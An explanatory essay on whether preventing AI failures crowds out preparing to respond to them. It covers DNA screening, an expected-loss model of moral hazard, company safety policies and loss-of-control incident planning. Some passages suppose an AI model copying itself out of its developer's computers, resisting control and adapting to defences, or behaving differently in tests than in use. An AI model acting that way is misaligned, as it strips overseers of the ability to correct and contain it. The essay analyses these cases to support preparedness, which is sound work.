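# Preventing AI failures and preparing to respond to them: does one crowd out the other?

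## How prevention and response can compete or help each other

Prevention lowers the probability of a failure. Response means detecting, containing and repairing a failure once it has begun, and includes the capacity built beforehand to do so. Nuclear operators, fire services, health ministries and bank regulators have long had to divide money, staff and attention between the two, and companies and governments that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) now have to do the same. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. The opposite worry is that good preparation makes failure seem less harmful, so the people who could prevent it make less effort to do so.

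Both concerns come up in a current debate about synthetic DNA. AI models may make it easier to create a dangerous pathogen, but building one from a design still requires the genetic material, and laboratories commonly order DNA from commercial suppliers. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening those orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA sequence) with software that a government standards institute has verified. They must also check the customer's identity and report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect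 in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories.

This kind of screening will let some orders through. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out in a Chinese news report, 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that an attacker could buy many shorter fragments from different suppliers and join them together. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening necessary but only one tool among many. Gronvall wanted more resources for vaccine development and hospital readiness, which would help whether the next pandemic was natural or caused by people.

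Hospitals and screening may compete for money, since Congress could spend the same dollar on either. A government with excellent vaccines may also feel less urgency about the laboratories that the screening rules leave out. But screening can also make hospitals more useful, because a flagged order can give health authorities early warning.

### The line between prevention and response

Experts disagree on whether DNA screening counts as prevention or response. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats, put screening in their chapter on prevention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists it among measures for building "societal resilience", alongside protocols for handling cyberattacks.

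Whether a measure is prevention or response depends on which event counts as the failure. Suppose a user gets around an AI model's safeguards against misuse, obtains a plan for a pathogen and orders the DNA. The supplier's software flags the order, and the supplier refuses it. If the failure is the misuse of the model, the supplier was responding, because the safeguards had already failed and the refusal limited the consequences. If the failure is a biological attack, the supplier was preventing it, because nobody had yet fallen ill. Similarly, a stock of vaccines is both a response to an outbreak and a means of preventing a pandemic.

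A claim such as "we spend too much on prevention" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker says which failure is to be prevented. An AI company could call DNA screening a response measure and a health ministry could call it prevention, even if they agree entirely on how much to spend on it.

Preparedness means building response capacity in advance, through drills, stockpiles, backups and agreed lines of command, though some writers also use the word for prevention. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to absorb a failure, keep working and recover. It is broader than response because it includes features that help without anyone reacting, such as spare capacity in a power grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience more broadly still, to include the ability to "resist" a shock before it occurs. It therefore counts DNA screening as resilience, and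 it acknowledges that its categories often overlap.

The wording can bias an argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes incident response and resilience as necessary, "particularly when prevention is difficult". Few people would object to that, but under the wide definition of resilience, money for resilience may be spent on prevention, in which case the statement gives a budget officer very little guidance.

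### A model of expected loss

The economic version of the distinction comes from *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972), which separates spending that lowers the probability of a loss (self-protection) from spending that lowers its size (self-insurance). *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) gives examples from computer security: firewalls, access controls and phishing training make a successful attack less likely, while backups, disaster recovery and incident response limit the losses if one occurs.

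A small model shows how the two interact. Let *x* be spending on prevention and *y* spending on response. The probability of the failure is p(x), which falls as *x* rises, and the damage if it happens is L(y), which falls as *y* rises. Then

total cost = p(x)L(y) + x + y.

The product p(x)L(y) is the expected loss, meaning the average loss over many repetitions of the same gamble.

In an example with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, the probability of a failure is p = 0.1/(1+x) and the loss if it happens is L = 1000/(1+y), where x is spending on prevention, y is spending on response, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. With no spending, the failure has a one-in-ten chance and would cost 1,000, so the expected loss is 100. The first unit of prevention halves the probability, and each later unit reduces it by less.

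Suppose first that no response is available, so *y* is zero. Total cost is then 100/(1+x) + x. More prevention is worth buying as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Each additional unit costs one and reduces the expected loss by about 100/(1+x)², which equals one when *x* is 9. At that point the probability is 0.01, the expected loss is 10 and the total cost is 19.

If society can also buy response, total cost becomes 100/((1+x)(1+y)) + x + y. Prevention and response enter this expression in the same way, so the best amounts are equal and satisfy (1+x)³ = 100, which gives about 3.64 for each. The probability of the failure rises to about 0.022, but the damage falls from 1,000 to about 215, and the expected loss falls to about 4.6. Total cost falls from 19 to about 11.9.

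Prevention has fallen by more than half and the failure is more than twice as likely, but this is the right decision. Better response has greatly reduced the damage from each failure, so each unit of prevention now averts less damage. A fall in prevention that is justified for this reason is called efficient substitution. Someone who looked only at the prevention budget and the accident rate would mistake it for neglect.

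The result changes when the party that chooses prevention does not bear the whole loss. In this case, an AI developer chooses *x* and bears a quarter of the damage, while the public bears the rest and pays for response. The quarter is an assumption, but it is realistic that the developer bears only part of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks. The developer now minimises 25/((1+x)(1+y)) + x. The table shows the developer's choice with no public response and with a response budget of 3, next to the two cases above.

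| Who chooses prevention | Prevention *x* | Response *y* | Probability | Damage if it happens | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, no response available | 9 | 0 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 19 |
| Society, response available | 3.64 | 3.64 | 0.022 | 215 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Developer, no response | 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 24 |
| Developer, public response | 1.5 | 3 | 0.04 | 250 | 10 | 14.5 |
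| Prevention held at 4, public response | 4 | 3 | 0.02 | 250 | 5 | 12 |

When the public pays for response, the developer cuts prevention from 4 to 1.5 and the probability of failure doubles. If prevention had stayed at 4, the expected loss would have been 5 instead of 10. None of this cut is efficient, because with a response budget of 3, society's total cost is lowest when the developer still spends 4 on prevention. This is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Moral hazard existed before the response programme too, since the developer spent 4 when 9 would have been best for society.

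The response was still worth paying for, because it halved the expected loss and cut the total cost from 24 to 14.5. The developer received 5 of the 9.5 saved, although the public paid for all of the response. On these numbers, withholding the response would make everyone worse off, so the remedy is to make the developer bear more of the loss or to require it to keep prevention at 4.

That conclusion depends on the shape of p(x). Suppose instead that every further unit of prevention cuts the probability by the same percentage, say 39%. The value of another unit to the developer is then proportional to the expected loss, so the developer stops spending at the same expected loss however good the response is. If response cuts the damage to a quarter, the developer lets the probability rise fourfold. With the other numbers as before, the expected loss is 8 with or without the response programme.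 The public has paid 3 for the programme, and the developer has saved about 2.8 on prevention. The developer's motive to spend less on prevention can therefore cancel some or all of the benefit of response, and only evidence about real behaviour can show which.

The example so far assumes that response works on every failure, but some failures may be irrecoverable, meaning too large or too fast for any response to contain or repair. If one accident in ten is irrecoverable and the developer's choices stay as in the table, the probability of an irrecoverable accident doubles from 0.002 to 0.004 when the public buys response. Response also lowers the cost of ordinary accidents, so society may still be better off with it. But if an irrecoverable accident costs more than 4,250, a little over four times the cost of an ordinary accident with no response, society would be better off without the response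 programme.

A catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity would far exceed the threshold of four times the harm of an ordinary accident. The possibility of such a catastrophe doesn't change the developer's choices, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, so damage beyond a certain size adds nothing to its losses.

### When the costs are linked

The model adds *x* and *y* as if the two budgets were independent, while Chong studies what happens when they interact. If a company's prevention and recovery teams compete for the same budget and staff, more of one raises the cost of adding to the other, so the two are substitutes. If a single security upgrade supplies information and equipment that both teams need, more of one lowers the cost of adding to the other, so they are complements. If separate vendors provide prevention and recovery at separate prices, neither affects the cost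 of the other.

Better response lowers the value of prevention, even when the two have independent budgets, because there is less damage to avert. Shared costs alone therefore don't determine whether the two compete or help each other. Spending on one becomes a reason to spend more on the other only if an upgrade that serves both saves enough to outweigh this effect.

Chong also finds that how a decision-maker measures risk can make it best not to combine prevention and response. One common measure, Value-at-Risk, is the largest loss that remains after excluding a fixed share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Once prevention brings the probability of a loss below 1%, the measure excludes that loss, however large it is. Under this measure, the best plan is always to do nothing, to spend only on prevention until the probability meets the threshold, or to spend only on response. Tail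 Value-at-Risk instead averages the losses in the worst share of outcomes, which can make a mixture of prevention and response the best plan.

The finding matters outside finance because many safety rules limit the probability of an accident. An operator that meets the limit gets no credit for also preparing to respond to one.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) makes the best-known argument for funding every layer of defence against the most extreme risks. It describes three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response makes it less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in human extinction. The paper defines response more broadly than the United Nations definition it cites, which covers emergency services and public assistance during and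 immediately after a disaster. The paper also counts work done in advance that limits the damage later. It uses resilience more narrowly than usual, to mean mainly the ability of humanity as a whole to recover.

A risk causes extinction only if it passes all three layers, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e.

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe causes extinction. Both *g* and *e* are conditional on the risk having passed the previous layer.

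Because the three factors multiply, halving any of them halves *p*. Suppose *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1, so that *p* is 0.01. Halving *c*, the chance of a catastrophe, lowers *p* to 0.005, and so does halving *g*, the chance that a catastrophe becomes global. But subtracting the same amount from each factor has different effects. Taking 0.1 off *c* lowers *p* by 0.005, while taking 0.1 off *g* lowers it by only 0.002. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times with the money they have.

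A probability close to one is usually hard to halve. Their example is a large asteroid. If its impact causes a catastrophe, that catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and emergency services can do little about that. The money should go into prevention, by finding and deflecting asteroids, and into resilience, by securing food production. They also consider a scenario in which an AI system improves rapidly and unexpectedly and then turns on people. They classify it as growing by "leverage", in a few very large steps, which leaves few opportunities to intervene. If that is right, response to such a failure will be hard to improve, although blocking even one step would help a great deal.

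The advice to fund all three layers depends on diminishing returns. The first money spent on a layer buys the cheapest improvements. Eventually the next improvement there costs more than a first improvement in another layer, and the planner should switch. With a large budget, the planner ends up spending substantially on every layer that has a decent chance of stopping the risk. A small budget may run out before switching is worthwhile, in which case it should all go to one layer. People who cite the paper for the general rule that all three layers deserve money tend to leave out the condition that the budget be large enough, which matters for a field whose budget is small.

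The formula is also limited to extinction, so a disaster that kills a billion people and then stops adds nothing to *p*. Anyone who wants to avoid such disasters too has an extra reason to favour prevention, because stopping a catastrophe at the start also averts harms short of extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they do not consider interactions between the layers, and this is the limit that matters most for crowding out. They give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which slow the spread of disease but might also slow research on a treatment. In the formula, *c* stays fixed while someone works on *g*. If halving *g* leads governments or companies to relax so much that *c* doubles, *p* ends up unchanged. The case for defence in depth is sound if the layers are roughly independent, which depends on how people behave.

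### Six ways one can affect the other

Crowding out occurs when more effort on prevention causes less effort on response, or the reverse. Several mechanisms can produce it, and they need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them when looking at real cases.

Prevention and response compete most plainly when they share a budget. If a legislature or a company fixes a total for safety, money spent on one is unavailable for the other. But the total is often less fixed than it looks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, known investments in resilience to AI risks remain small relative to investment in AI overall, so prevention and response may both lose far more to the building of new systems than to each other. Showing that a shared budget caused one to crowd out the other requires evidence that money or staff moved from one to the other.

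Efficient substitution looks the same from outside as harmful crowding out, because prevention falls as response improves in both cases. In efficient substitution, the total cost also falls as far as it can. A cut in prevention is probably efficient if the people who made it understand the losses and bear them.

When those who neglect prevention do not bear the losses, the likely explanation is moral hazard, as when a bank takes larger risks because it expects a government rescue. Changing who pays for the losses can reduce moral hazard. As Chong recounts, Ehrlich and Becker showed that market insurance and self-protection can be complements, so insurance can encourage prevention. If an insurer can observe a customer's precautions and lowers the premium for them, the customer has a reason to take more.

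Risk compensation means behaving less carefully because one feels better protected. It can happen even when no third party would cover the losses. Some of it may be efficient substitution on a small scale, but people act on how safe they feel, and they can overestimate their protection. Preparing for a danger can also have the opposite effect, known as risk salience, and make people take the danger more seriously. An evacuation drill may leave a town's residents more careless or more worried, and theory is not enough to predict which.

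Fifth, promises about prevention can hinder planning for response. An organisation that has promised the public that an accident cannot happen may refuse to plan for one, because planning would mean admitting that it is possible. This happened in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident. A larger response budget would not help much with this problem. Blame may make it worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that holding people culpable for creating risks gives them a reason to conceal those risks as well as to avoid them.

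Finally, prevention and response can make each other more effective. Prevention can give responders more time to prepare. If safeguards on AI models delay the first serious misuse by two years, vaccine developers have two more years to work. Response can also improve prevention when investigators trace how a failure began and engineers close the gap. Sometimes a single measure serves both purposes. Under the new American policy, NTI explains, verified screening software will report flagged DNA orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the check that blocks an order also starts an investigation. Response can even directly lower the probability of a deliberate attack, because an attacker who expects hospitals and vaccine makers to contain an outbreak quickly has less to gain from causing one. Accidents can't be deterred this way, so for them the benefit has to come from added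 time or learning.

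## AI company safety policies and the case that response is neglected

A frontier safety policy is a leading AI company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before its training or release can continue. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. Twelve developers had published one by 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mengesha's complaint that response is neglected is mainly about these policies, so checking it should start with their current texts.

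### How a policy works

METR (2025) lists the common elements of AI companies' safety policies. Among other things, the policies set capability thresholds, protect the model's weights (the learned numbers, which let anyone who has them run the model), restrict dangerous uses, and state when the company will halt a release.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and what minimum abilities it would need to do so. It calls each such set of abilities a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with modest resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches another if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

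Before first releasing a model outside the company, Google tests how close it is to each critical level. The testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that real users might add, because a model tested without them can seem less capable than it is. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, in case a later version passes the level between tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff draw up what Google calls a "response plan". This plan responds to a test result, usually by adding safeguards, so it is a form of prevention.

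Some safeguards protect the weights from theft. Others limit what users can do with the model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and suspending accounts. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a checkable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A Google governance body then decides whether to approve the release.

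Companies can also choose a partial release. On September 30, 2026, Google gave only a restricted group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Anthropic's first policy was stricter than its current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of those competitors can make a strong case that their own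 models are safe. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. "Preparedness" in the title means getting ready for more capable models, which in practice is mostly prevention. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This second document covers risks of severe harm, including a model contributing to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI sorts capabilities into tiers and does not deploy a model while the remaining risk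 exceeds an acceptable level.

### What the companies plan for after a failure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no section on responding to an incident, though it includes measures for catching misuse quickly. For models that could help a well-funded team design new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic also promises to write recommendations on early detection and response and share them with policymakers. The company's plans for responding to safety incidents are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with a new California law. Anthropic said then that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary.

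Google treats incidents mainly as a source of lessons for its next risk assessment. Its framework recommends stronger security for models at several of the critical levels, which may include a round-the-clock team to respond to break-ins. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share information with governments. The framework has no procedure for containing a failure in the outside world.

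OpenAI's newer document goes furthest on incident response. Under the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff receive reports of possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and decide whether each is a real incident and how severe it is. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its root cause, and the company may review it afterwards to record what it learned. Finally, the company checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

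The voluntary policies are almost entirely about prevention, and most of the response planning is in documents that the companies wrote to satisfy regulators. Someone who read only the voluntary policies would therefore underestimate how much the companies have planned for failure. But the narrower complaint about coordination is still correct. OpenAI's section on incidents provides for reports to the authorities and other outreach where advisable, but it does not set out how OpenAI would work with a cloud company, a rival developer or an electricity operator during a crisis.

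One part of Google's framework supports the opposite worry, that the prospect of good response weakens prevention. Google accepts that well-resourced governments might want to steal the weights of models that could greatly help cyberattackers. It still advises against the higher levels of security for these models, because automated cyber-defence and "social adaptation" could limit the damage after a theft and the extra security would slow innovation. This could be an efficient substitution if the defences work. But other organisations would suffer most of the attacks, and the framework does not make anyone responsible for building the defences. The framework is evidence of how a company reasons, but it does not show whether Google spent less on security as a result, because it gives no figures for what Google would otherwise have spent.

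### Mengesha's argument

Mengesha begins by claiming that prevention cannot be complete. Even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system of people and machines. For example, if a safeguard has a 99% chance of stopping each dangerous event, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 events gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A society that expects many such events should therefore expect some failures.

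Responding to a failure takes many organisations. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but does not then improve itself. The developer knows the model, a cloud company may control the machines it is running on, infrastructure operators can protect their own systems, and a government can issue orders. None of them has authority over all the others. A failure can also start as one type of hazard and do its damage as another, as in Mengesha's example of a cyberattack that disables a laboratory's biosafety controls. Companies sort their thresholds by type of hazard, so such a failure may not trigger anyone's plan.

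Other industries have dealt with this by assigning roles in advance. In the United States, each critical sector has a designated federal agency that brings together its owners and operators. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so that officials in different countries can understand each other's reports. AI has no shared vocabulary or agreed path for escalating an alarm, and Mengesha argues that the AI industry cannot wait decades to develop them through experience, as the older industries did.

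Finally, the benefits of readiness are spread across society, while the costs fall on the organisations that must slow development, limit a product or pay for capacity that stands idle. Suppose a shared crisis centre would cost 4 and save each of ten organisations 1. Together they would gain 10, so the centre is worth building. But no organisation would build it alone, because it would pay 4 to gain 1, and each would prefer the others to pay. Economists call something like this a public good. Mengesha adds that companies have reasons to keep their intentions vague, because a published commitment to act at a certain point reduces their freedom later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. As a result, too little response capacity gets built.

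This explains why response is scarce, but not why it should be scarcer than prevention, which is also a public good. Google describes the safety and security of frontier models as a "global public good". Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause: if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate change, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay. But players in these games pay to avert the catastrophe, so the result applies at least as much to prevention.

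Control may better explain the difference. A company can test and restrict its own model without anyone else's agreement, and it gets some of the benefit, because a dangerous product can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. But it can't arrange a national response by itself, and a plan that depends on a cloud provider is of little use until the provider has a matching plan.

### The Scenario Response Registry

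Mengesha proposes that organisations show each other their plans before a crisis. A public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry, a collection of "if-then" plans for specified emergencies. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. The list of scenarios would be revised in light of drills and real incidents. It could be widely available, with access to the plans restricted to those who needed them.

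In the case of the escaped model, the developer might state in its filing that it would ask the cloud company to shut down the affected machines. The cloud company might state that it would do so only on a government order, and the agency might state that it would issue an order only after the developer had confirmed the escape with technical evidence. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they could delay the shutdown by days. The registry would reveal this problem while there was still time to fix it.

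Organisations would need a reason to file serious plans. Mengesha suggests that good plans could earn them access to publicly funded computing power, eligibility for government contracts or lighter treatment by regulators. Organisations might also post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Regulators could use a plan's quality score to decide how often to audit the company and how much capital it must hold.

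Some of these incentives could backfire. If "lighter treatment" meant fewer safety requirements, a company could do less prevention in exchange for writing a good response plan, which is what critics of preparedness fear. Regulators could avoid this by limiting the rewards to things like computing power and contracts. The bond also gives a company a reason to choose a trigger that is unlikely to be met or hard to prove, so someone independent would have to judge both the trigger's wording and whether it has been met.

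Mengesha also acknowledges that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, and that companies and agencies might try to influence the choice. Organisations could file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, which might make everyone feel safer than they are. Mengesha doesn't think global agreement is likely while governments and companies distrust each other, and proposes starting with national registries, bilateral agreements or groups of companies. A minimal version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated emergency as it unfolds.

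### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Researchers have studied the gap in response most closely for loss of control, in which an AI system operates without effective human oversight. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, examines how well the US government could detect and respond to loss of control, the theft of a powerful model and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. It recommends that the government prepare for such threats as it does for terrorism and pandemics, by monitoring for them and writing response plans in advance.

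In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies still had no common framework. Experts did not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on what the best warning signs would be. Detection depended largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. There were also no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition, escalation procedures with regular training exercises, and channels through which employees could raise an alarm. They also asked governments to consider mandatory incident reporting.

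Somani and colleagues also found that ordinary security tools may not be enough to contain an AI system, and that containment may fail altogether if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Better coordination would not solve this technical problem, because if nobody knows how to contain a certain kind of failure, the plans listed for it in a registry will not work.

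*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reports that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system has begun to operate outside human control. To try to fill this gap, the paper separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the costly cases, responders first contain the system by cutting off infrastructure it depends on. They must then remove the threat before restoring service, or the problem could start again.

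The right form of containment depends on the cause. An accident might happen because many automated systems interact too fast for people to supervise, even if none of them is working against human control. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. An AI system that deliberately resists control could adapt to a fixed defence, so responders would need measures they can escalate step by step, with legal authority agreed in advance.

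The most drastic steps, such as shutting down communications or electricity, could themselves kill people, so officials may hesitate to order them even when they are necessary. Gruetzemacher argues that secure supplies of food and medicine, which make a country more resilient in general, would also make officials more willing to order a shutdown, because they would know that society could get through it.

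No response plan can help once regaining control is impossible, so these failures are irrecoverable. Gruetzemacher proposes turning as many of them as possible into damaging but recoverable ones, for instance by building physical shut-off controls into energy infrastructure. Gruetzemacher classifies such measures as resilience, though they are also prevention because they stop failures from becoming irrecoverable. Gruetzemacher also considers them politically easier than slowing AI development, and others have gone further and proposed resilience instead of restrictions.

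Response planning is a young but growing field. Gruetzemacher lists four earlier frameworks for responding to loss of control, all from 2025 or 2026.

### Laws and agreements in late 2026

The firmest obligations concern reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the law, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and face fines if they break the commitments in their published frameworks. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply.

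A 15-day deadline is useful for investigating an incident and warning others about its cause, but it is much too long to help contain an attack that spreads within hours. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed the same deadline for a US federal law, for incidents including the theft of a model's weights. The same document recommends public investment in disease surveillance, stockpiles and response capacity, on the grounds that these take years to build and nobody can create them during a crisis.

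Governments have also begun to add AI to their existing emergency plans. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for expanding federal guides on cyber incident response to cover AI systems. Those guides direct federal agencies and place no duties on AI companies. China included AI safety in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which directs officials at all levels of government. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the Chinese national standards committee TC260, includes coordinated response and the prevention of loss of control among its principles.

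International commitments are weaker. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, six countries and ten companies promised in November 2026 to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Later that month, the British prime minister's office announced that during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 it would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering the disclosure of risks and incidents.

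Rehearsals for AI incidents are harder to find than rules about them. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a tabletop exercise with technology companies on an AI security incident. Neither Anthropic's summary of SB 53 nor OpenAI's description of its incident plan mentions drills. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises, and Mengesha considers them essential even to a minimal registry. The AI incidents of 2026 have since tested some companies' arrangements in practice.

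### Did the emphasis on prevention cause the shortage?

The complaint about AI policy combines the claim that response capacity is scarce with the claim that the emphasis on prevention made it scarce.

There is fairly good evidence that response planning is scarce. Mengesha, Somani and colleagues, and Gruetzemacher all find major gaps, and the companies' own policies largely support their findings. All three argue for more response planning, so they may stress what is missing, but readers can check the central point by looking for a joint crisis procedure in the policies. The size of the shortage is unknown. Mengesha gives no figures for how AI safety money is divided between prevention and response, and the Anthropic and Google policies do not state a budget for either. The number of published documents is a poor substitute for these figures, because one well-equipped response team may matter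 more than a dozen frameworks.

There is much less evidence that prevention causes this neglect. The simplest mechanism would be a shared budget, but none of these works shows money or staff moving from response to prevention. Mengesha attributes the neglect to response being a public good, which would make it scarce even if companies spent nothing on prevention. Mengesha also describes the opposite effect, in which governance has to rely more and more on prevention because institutions cannot respond together.

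Timing may also explain some of the imbalance. A company has to decide whether a model is safe enough before releasing it, but can postpone planning for a failure that may never come. Some of the shortage is also technical, since nobody has yet developed reliable ways to contain a highly capable system that resists control.

Anthropic published a framework covering incident response in December 2025 as a result of a California law that also requires companies to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law therefore increased planning for both prevention and response. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, a change it attributes to competition from other developers. The timing of these changes could easily be misread as evidence that better preparation weakened prevention.

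Mengesha holds that prevention still matters most for existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and does not argue for reducing it. The argument is about where an additional dollar or hour would now do the most good. If the public-goods explanation is right, cutting a company's testing budget would not produce a national response plan, because the company would still have no reason to pay for one. A government would have to fund the plan itself or require AI companies, cloud providers and infrastructure operators to prepare it together.

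## The proposal to build resilience instead of restricting AI models

Mengesha wants AI companies and governments to plan for failures without doing less to prevent them. Other researchers propose a larger shift, away from controls on AI models and towards protecting the people, software and institutions that a misused model could harm.

### Adapting to capabilities that have already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to serious damage into five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI act on the first two steps, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who can use them. Adaptation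 acts on the last three, and is meant to reduce harm without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into its computers and sells weapon designs to a foreign government. The company can try to avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the police can help by making punishment a credible threat. If the emails arrive anyway, the company can defend itself with staff training, software that flags suspicious messages, and a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets the files, the company and the government can remedy some of the damage. False documents the company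 planted among the real ones may mislead the buyer, and the government can make it less attractive for engineers to work for the foreign state, which may need their know-how to use the designs.

A companion blog post, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, applies the same steps to a financial scam, where the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims. Compensation helps the victims but spreads the loss without reducing it, because the criminal still has the money.

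If the failure is the theft of the files, hiding contact details and training staff count as prevention because they make the theft less likely, and only the remedy counts as response. Moving effort from restricting AI models to adaptation therefore doesn't have to reduce prevention, but it often shifts the work and cost of prevention from the AI developer to everyone else.

Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on models to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards also fail because users find ways around them, and small teams can cheaply remove them from any model whose weights they have. Controls can also block legitimate uses, since one that stops a terrorist from learning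 about viruses may stop a medical student from doing so.

They still call adaptation a complement to controls on models. They recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adapt, and staged release is itself a control.

### The argument against relying on restriction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University make a stronger claim in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI poses risks even its developers do not foresee. Thompson thought this could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

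Kapoor and Narayanan compare such restrictions with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. That effort was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for longer than that, a government would also have to restrict open-weight models, and might end up licensing every release.

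Restriction therefore relies solely on controlling access to the model. A cheaper way to train models could remove that control for everyone at once, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that the damage will be "that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". Resilience spreads the defences across many organisations, so one breakthrough doesn't defeat them all.

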